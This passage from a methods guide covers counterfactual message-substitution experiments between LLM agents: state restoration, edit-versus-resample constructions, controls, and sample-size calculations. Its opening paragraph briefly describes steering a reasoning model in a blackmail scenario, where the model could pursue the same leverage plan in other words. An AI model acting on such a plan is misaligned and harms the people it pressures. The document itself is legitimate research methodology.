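In an informal comparison of ways to steer reasoning models, fixed text inserted at random positions generally changed behaviour more than resampling did. This seems to contradict the main result, but the resampling only regenerated text until a listed phrase, such as "leverage" in a blackmail scenario, disappeared. It didn't select sentences with a particular meaning, so the model could continue with the same plan in other words.

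### From a model's own reasoning to another agent's message

These results come from models continuing their own reasoning, and they may not carry over to a receiver that sees only another agent's text.

The value of g(m) depends on the message and the receiver's context, not on how likely the sender was to write the message. Implausibility can therefore change the receiver's behaviour only through something the receiver can see. For instance, the report of two timeouts copied from another run is the wrong message for estimating the effect of this tester's doubt, but without the tester's log, the release agent sees nothing odd to react to.

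The weak effect of same-model sentences is therefore the result least likely to hold for messages, unless the receiver can check them against a shared file such as the build log.

The effect of out-of-character text depends on what else the receiver has read. A release agent that has read thirty terse reports from the tester has reason to notice an apologetic full sentence, while an agent reading its first report has nothing to compare it with. The same handwritten doubt could therefore produce a large bias late in a project and almost none at the start. In either case, the receiver shouldn't react to the message as text wrongly attributed to itself, because it never expected to have written it. The label on a text does still affect how much weight a model gives it.

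Who wrote a message may affect how the receiver processes it, even when the author isn't labeled. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some written by four other models, and found that the entropy of its next-token predictions was lowest for its own text. The gap was widest when the text appeared as the model's own turn, but it was also present when the text appeared in the user's turn, which is closer to how a receiver reads a message. The gap was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (natural-log units) in models with about 70 billion.

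If the tester and the release agent are copies of one model, a rewrite by a different model may read as less familiar to the release agent than a genuine report. If they are different models, a rewrite by the release agent's own model may read as more familiar than anything the tester sends. G. and Lindsey measured entropy and didn't test agents at work, so these differences may not affect the release agent's decision.

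A receiver may also dismiss a message because it disagrees with the content. In the preference experiment from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, the odds that a model returned to its usual answer were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher after text that opposed that answer than after text that supported it. Returning to the usual answer had almost no correlation with saying that the text was foreign (r = 0.08). So if the release agent dismisses a handwritten doubt, its decision and comments won't show whether the cause was odd wording or the agent's preference for shipping. Sampled doubts can separate these explanations because they lack the odd wording.

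As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to give one receiver hand-edited, minimally edited and resampled versions of the same message and compare the results. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* used both real partner messages and fixed handwritten ones. But it compared the real messages only with filler or no message, and the handwritten ones only with each other, so it doesn't estimate B.

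*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) may be the closest published comparison. It studied pairs of Qwen3-4B agents in which one had the right answer and the other a wrong one. The receiver saw either no message, only the sender's answer, or the sender's full text. Across four benchmarks, receivers who saw the full text were 12 to 42 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong answer than those who saw only the answer, but 16 to 38 points less likely to keep a right one. The average of the two changes on each benchmark ranged from −3.3 to +6.6 points, and all four confidence intervals included zero.

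These messages differ in content and length, so the experiment doesn't test plausibility, but it does show how a bias could go unnoticed. If a receiver gives less weight to implausible messages, it will make fewer corrections and fewer mistakes, so its overall accuracy may hardly change. An experimenter who compares edited and sampled messages should therefore count how often the receiver adopts the sender's answer, separately for right and wrong answers.

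Until someone runs the full comparison, experimenters can estimate B for their own receiver in contexts where the sender produces the target feature. They give the receiver both edited and sampled messages and take the difference between its average responses to each. To apply that estimate where the sender never produces the feature, they must assume that the receiver reacts to the edits in the same way. They can't check this assumption because those contexts have no sampled messages with the feature.

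## Running the experiment and reporting it

Once the experimenter has chosen a comparison and prepared the messages, the work has five steps.

1. Restore the receiver, and everything it can read or change, to the state just before it read the logged message.
2. Substitute the new message and check the exact prompt that the receiver will get.
3. Let the receiver and any later agents continue, making every decision afresh.
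4. Repeat this with several messages, and several times with each.
5. Compare the results with controls that start from the same state.

A release agent that reads one prompt and answers once is easy to restore, because the prompt is its whole state. An agent that has already called tools, changed files or logged in to a service takes more care to restore.

### Restoring the state

Rerunning the whole system from the start is simple, but *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) points out that the upstream models would then write different reports, which could change the outcome. Its experiments instead continue one fixed record of the earlier steps in three ways: with one part of the system intact, with that part broken, and with it broken and then repaired. Automatic checks confirm that the earlier steps are identical in all three and that the break and the repair took effect. In a message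 experiment, the third version would put the logged message back with the same code that inserts the substitutes. If the receiver then behaves differently from an unedited rerun, the code has changed something besides the message.

One common way to get back to the fixed point is to save a snapshot of the files, databases and running program, and reload it. Another is to repeat the recorded actions from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this and checks that every tool result matches the record byte for byte before changing anything.

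The third way is to run the program again but use recorded results to answer its calls. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the replay code checks that each call matches the recorded one, returns the recorded result, and stops if they differ. Live calls resume at the point of the intervention. This suits hosted models because it doesn't require generating the earlier messages again.

Reusing the original random seeds does not replace any of these. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) repeated a failed run with the same model, prompts and seeds, and the new run differed from the part of the old one that had finished. The study kept the complete new run instead of joining its ending to the old beginning.

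### A matching snapshot can still be wrong

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used 24 states from a benchmark of tool-using tasks in which tools fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored a byte-identical snapshot of each state, started the program with the original seed, and compared what followed with the live run.

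The restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the live run's position in its stream of random numbers, so the restored run drew from a different point in the stream and different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, the runs did not diverge in any of the 24 states at either failure rate.

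Comparing the restored copies with one another or checking the final grade would not have revealed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade never changed because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A language model might react differently to a failed call, but the experiment didn't test that. An experimenter should compare a restored run with a separate reference, either the live continuation or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions.

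Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show that the result also depends on what the experimenter compares. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and shopping apps, without calling a model. They replayed each run twice under each of two settings, for 284 replays in total. A run passed if its printed outputs, database changes and benchmark verdict all matched the record both times.

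| What had to match | Declared settings | Random generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the 26-run gap in the first row came from printed expiry times for login tokens. Ignoring the printed text shrinks the gap to four runs, in which the database contents differed. One run never finished, so its final state is unknown. Ignoring the printed text is reasonable for recorded code, which runs the same way whatever the tools print. It is riskier for a language model, which reads that text and may act on it.

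One run passed all three checks under both settings, but a further program that logged out and then reused an earlier login token worked only under the declared settings. Under the other, resetting the generator had made every login return the same token, so logging out cancelled the earlier login too. Resetting the generator before every step is therefore not a safe general repair.

Most message experiments compare rates over many runs, so the restored run only needs to match the live one in its distribution of outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend setting an acceptable margin in advance and measuring the agreement. Suppose the experimenter runs the release agent 200 times from a snapshot and 200 times from a rebuilt state, with the logged report in place. At a release rate near 90%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±6 points, so an observed difference of up to 4 points would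 show that the two release rates agree to within 10 points.

A hosted model may not reproduce its responses exactly, even with a fixed seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched. A model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls.

### Which copy of the message to change

A message between agents usually exists in at least two places, the sender's history and the receiver's prompt, and may also appear in a shared log or a third agent's summary. Changing only the receiver's copy shows how the receiver responds to a different message. If the sender's copy is changed to match, the experiment shows what happens when, as far as either agent can tell, the sender wrote that different message.

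The choice matters only if the sender, or another agent that has a copy, acts again before the experimenter measures the outcome. If the release agent decides straight after reading the report, changing its copy is enough.

In a longer exchange, the tester's next message can restore a doubt that the experimenter removed from its earlier report. If only the release agent's copy was changed, the tester still has the original report in its history and may refer back to it. Changing the tester's copy too makes that less likely, but the test log and any hidden reasoning still give the tester grounds for doubt. The tester may also detect that its report was changed.

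In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) designed an experiment that measures this kind of repair. They trained pairs of small neural networks to coordinate by sending each other single symbols, and each network also saw an echo of its own last symbol. The researchers could change a symbol only in the sender's echo, only in what the receiver saw, or in the transmission itself, which changed it for both.

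To measure repair, they forced a mismatch between the symbol a network meant to send and the one that came back, then let the network choose its next symbol freely. They varied only the receiver's copy of that symbol. The receiver got the real symbol, silence, or a symbol the same sender had sent at the same step of another episode. They repeated this without a mismatch and subtracted the result, because a further message can be useful even when there is nothing to repair.

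The same design works for the tester and the release agent. The release rates below are invented and are for two conditions: delivering the tester's follow-up message, and replacing it with a bare acknowledgement.

| Report the release agent received | Follow-up delivered | Follow-up withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Logged report, with doubt | 28% | 30% |
| Clean substitute | 60% | 88% |

The effect of the follow-up that is due to repair is

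(60 − 88) − (28 − 30) = −26 points

Removing the doubt raises the release rate by 58 points when the follow-up is withheld, but by only 32 points when it is delivered, because the tester has restored part of what was missing. Both figures are correct. The first measures the effect of the report alone, and the second measures its effect in a team whose members can correct one another.

An experimenter should expect more repair after substituting an early message than after substituting a late one. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, the later symbol raised the receiver's accuracy about the sender's state by 25 percentage points when the mismatch came at the first step they tested, by 8 at the next, and by about 1 at the one after that, when the receiver already had the information.

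An agent's actions can also preserve the old message. If the tester opened a bug ticket when it wrote its doubtful report, the ticket remains after the experimenter changes the report, and the release agent may find it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that correcting the history while keeping the consequences of the original error can create a situation that would never arise. The experimenter can restart from before the ticket was opened, or remove the ticket as well and report the removal.

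### Why the logged outcome is the wrong baseline

Comparing the new runs with the logged run is misleading. In the running example, the release agent shipped in the logged run, and it ships in 90% of unedited reruns. If the experimenter adds a blank line to the report and the agent still ships in 90% of runs, the blank line has had no effect. But comparing those runs with the logged run would make it look as if the blank line had lowered the release rate from 100% to 90%.

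Shah's Causal Agent Replay, mentioned earlier, has to deal with this problem. It offers five ways to intervene at a step: draw the agent's decision again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. Substituting a message in the receiver's prompt is an edit to the history, while resampling the message means drawing the sender's decision again. The tool reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. Because a replay may not reproduce the recorded actions, it also reports how often that happens.

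Redrawing a step makes the agent make every later decision again, so a step that had no influence can appear to have caused the failure. For example, redrawing an irrelevant first step also redraws the decisive third step. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. After that step, the outcome no longer depends on the agent's choices. The rule works on his synthetic cases, but with few runs the interval for the decisive step may include zero, and the rule will then pick an earlier step or none.

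Messages can also have an effect only in combination. For example, the release agent might hold a release only when both the tester and a code reviewer express doubt. Replacing either doubtful message then removes the whole effect, so each seems fully responsible. Causal Agent Replay can divide the credit by averaging each step's contribution over different combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. In a synthetic case where two steps had to go wrong together, the total effect was 0.91, and the method attributed 0.44 to one step and 0.45 to the other.

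Canale and Soulis use a more direct baseline. ReplayRCA tests whether one model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds and update stock. The replay code restores the state before the chosen step t, executes the replacement a′, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's own action a. The score is

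causal repair = success rate after a′ − success rate after a

Canale and Soulis call the second term a paired placebo. It includes every effect of the restart itself, such as giving the agent another chance to notice its mistake. In a message experiment, the equivalent is the unedited rerun, started from the same point by the same method.

In their experiment, when they picked steps at random and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded although nothing had changed. Subtracting the placebo gave a score of −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

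The baseline also has to come from the same step as the intervention. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely succeeded when restarted before the first irreversible action. Restarts from that point succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.7% from random steps in the same runs. In one run, the agent's own action led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42, and one of five from step 43. Five continuations per step are too few to trust any one of these differences, but using a baseline from another step risks a large error.

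### Three controls

The unedited rerun shows how much the receiver's behaviour varies by chance. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Werewolf, a game in which players discuss and vote to find the hidden werewolves. They rewrote one player's speech in simpler or more varied language and replayed the day from a saved state. When they replayed it without rewriting the speech, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the night-time actions still differed from the original game.

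Simpler language raised the share of changed votes by only 2.1 points above the control level, and more varied language by 1.8, and both intervals include zero. Without the control, simpler language would have appeared to change 16% of the votes. To reduce noise, Li and colleagues also stored all model calls up to the first rewritten message and reused them in both the rewritten and unedited replays.

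The second control is a paraphrase that keeps both the meaning and the target feature, so it shows the effect of rewriting alone. When Li and colleagues compared the two language styles with a neutral paraphrase, the effects on votes were 4.2 and 3.9 points, about twice as large as in the comparison with the unedited rerun. This is partly because the paraphrase changed 2.1 points fewer votes than the rerun did, though that difference could easily be due to chance. None of the effects remained significant after correction for the 15 tests they ran. Reporting only the comparison with the paraphrase would have overstated the evidence.

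The experimenter has to check that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. In a companion experiment on politeness, Li and colleagues' rewrites first had to pass automatic checks of names, roles, actions and reasons. Two human readers then examined 49 of them, and both judged the meaning unchanged in only 63%, and in only one in 13 for indirect phrasing. The readers often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain, but automatic checks were clearly not enough. Hints are especially hard to paraphrase because being indirect often means leaving something out.

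If a rewrite failed the automatic checks twice, the replay used the original text. This happened in about 1% of the rewrites for language style. The experimenter should count these substitutions because a higher rate would dilute the measured effect.

The third control is an unfiltered resample, the plain resampling described earlier. In the running example, its release rate is 88.8%, close to the 90% for the unedited rerun. A large gap would mean either that the logged message was unusual for this sender or that the experimenter had restored the sender's context or settings wrongly. The experimenter can tell these apart by scoring the logged message with the earlier tests.

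The same draws also supply the messages without the target feature. It is fairer to compare sampled doubts with sampled clean reports than with the one logged report, because both sets then vary in the ways the tester's reports usually do.

| Construction | Unedited rerun | Same-meaning paraphrase | Unfiltered resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-edited message | Needed | A hand edit of similar size that leaves the feature alone | Useful for judging the logged message |
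| Minimal edit | Needed | Needed, from the same editor | Useful for judging the logged message |
| Resampled message | Needed | Not needed, since nobody rewrites the text | Needed |

### How many messages and how many runs

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a release agent that ships 50% of the time after sampled doubts ships 80% of the time after edited ones. Let a and b be the two rates and r their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is

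n = [1.96 √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

With a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and r = 0.65, this gives 38.5, or 39 runs per arm.

Runs that use the same message are not independent, because a message that persuades the release agent once will probably do so again. The within-message correlation ρ measures this dependence as the share of total variation that comes from differences between messages. It is 0 if the receiver treats all messages alike and 1 if each message always produces the same decision. In the example from the section on resampling, the release agent ships after 20% of the doubtful reports that recommend a rerun and 70% of those that don't. The variance between messages is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so ρ is 0.19. Other differences between the reports would raise ρ.

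With k runs per message, the number of runs has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

For ten runs per message and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so each arm needs about 39 × 3.7 ≈ 145 runs, which rounds up to 15 messages with ten runs each.

Using each message only once would require the fewest receiver runs, but sampling each doubt takes 50 draws from the tester on average. The table gives the total for the sampled arm, with ρ = 0.3.

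| Runs per message | Messages needed | Receiver runs | Sender draws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 1,950 | 1,989 |
| 5 | 18 | 90 | 900 | 990 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| 20 | 14 | 280 | 700 | 980 |

If drawing a message from the sender takes as much compute as running the receiver, ten runs per message is close to the most efficient choice. If drawing a message takes almost no compute, one or two runs per message is better. The formula assumes a large number of messages, so with about 15 messages per arm, adding one or two more is sensible.

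However many runs the experimenter makes, the number of messages can't fall below 39 × 0.3 = 11.7, or 12 in practice. This is why one handwritten message can't stand for a whole class. A thousand runs of a single message give

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) = 3.3

so they provide about as much information on doubtful messages in general as three independent runs, and only if the message was a random draw from that class. A handwritten sentence isn't even that, and its thousand runs contain no information about how the release rate varies from one message to another. To learn that, the experimenter has to write several versions, preferably with several people writing them.

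A small pilot can provide a rough estimate of ρ. Published designs give a rough idea of how many runs are needed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, in a plan they have not yet carried out, assume a correlation of about 0.2 within tasks. On that assumption, 864 runs per arm are equivalent to 400 to 550 independent runs, enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 points. Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, with five continuations of each, and estimate that they would need about 84 failed runs to separate two models whose scores differ by 10 points.

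The analysis has to use the same grouping. The simplest method is to calculate one release rate per message and compare the two sets of rates. If several messages come from the same test log, the log is the independent unit. Li and colleagues similarly resample whole games when they calculate intervals, because all the votes in one game share a history. Comparing edited and sampled messages from the same log removes differences between logs and may reduce the number of runs needed. Wu and Xiao reduce noise further by using the same random numbers in both arms, but Shah notes that this is hard with language models once their contexts diverge.

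### Choosing a construction

The three constructions have different weaknesses, and a good procedure can reduce some of them. *MASIF* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, uses an editing prompt designed to keep a replacement message in character. The editor sees the conversation up to the faulty message and has to preserve the agent's persona, format and style, fix only the stated error, and not anticipate later steps. But the prompt also describes the error, so the replacement may sound like the sender and still contain hindsight.

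| | Hand-edited message | Minimal edit | Resampled message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the target feature | Exact, and other laboratories can repeat the same text | Good, but the editor may change other things too | Weak, because other features come with it |
| Plausibility | Often poor, and has to be tested | Varies, and has to be tested | On-distribution if the context and settings match the original |
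| Cost | A person's time for each text, but no calls to the sender | A few model calls per message, plus checks | About 1 ÷ (rate of the feature) draws per message |
| Typical failure | The receiver reacts to odd wording or a contradiction | Unrequested changes, contradictions or hindsight | Too few draws have the feature, or a bundled feature causes the effect |
| Best use | Measuring the response to one specified text | Isolating a feature when sampling can't separate it from others | Estimating the effect of what this sender really writes |

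Using two constructions is better than using one if the budget allows it. If minimal edits and resampled messages give similar effects, the result is less likely to come from the editor's style or from features that changed along with the intended one. If the effects differ, the experimenter can look for the cause in the messages.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge the experiment or repeat it.

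- **Question:** the comparison, the definition of the target feature and the receiver's action that counts as the outcome.
- **Agents:** the model versions, dates, system prompts and sampling settings of the sender, the receiver and any editor.
- **Restoration:** the method, what the experimenter compared with the record and at what point, the measured agreement with a separate reference, and any runs with an unknown result.
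- **Copies:** which agents' copies changed, and whether the sender could write again before the outcome.
- **Messages:** the full texts and editing prompts, the number of draws, acceptances and rejections, and how often the original text went out because a rewrite failed.
- **Plausibility:** the tests, the thresholds chosen in advance, and the results for genuine messages as well as substituted ones.
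- **Controls:** the outcome rate for each control, not only the differences between arms.
- **Sample:** the number of contexts, messages per context and runs per message, the spread of results between messages, and intervals that treat the message or context as the unit.
- **Tests:** every comparison made, including those that found nothing, and the correction for multiple tests.
- **Scope:** whether the result applies to this sender's own messages, to a sender with a changed prompt or changed evidence, or only to the exact texts used.
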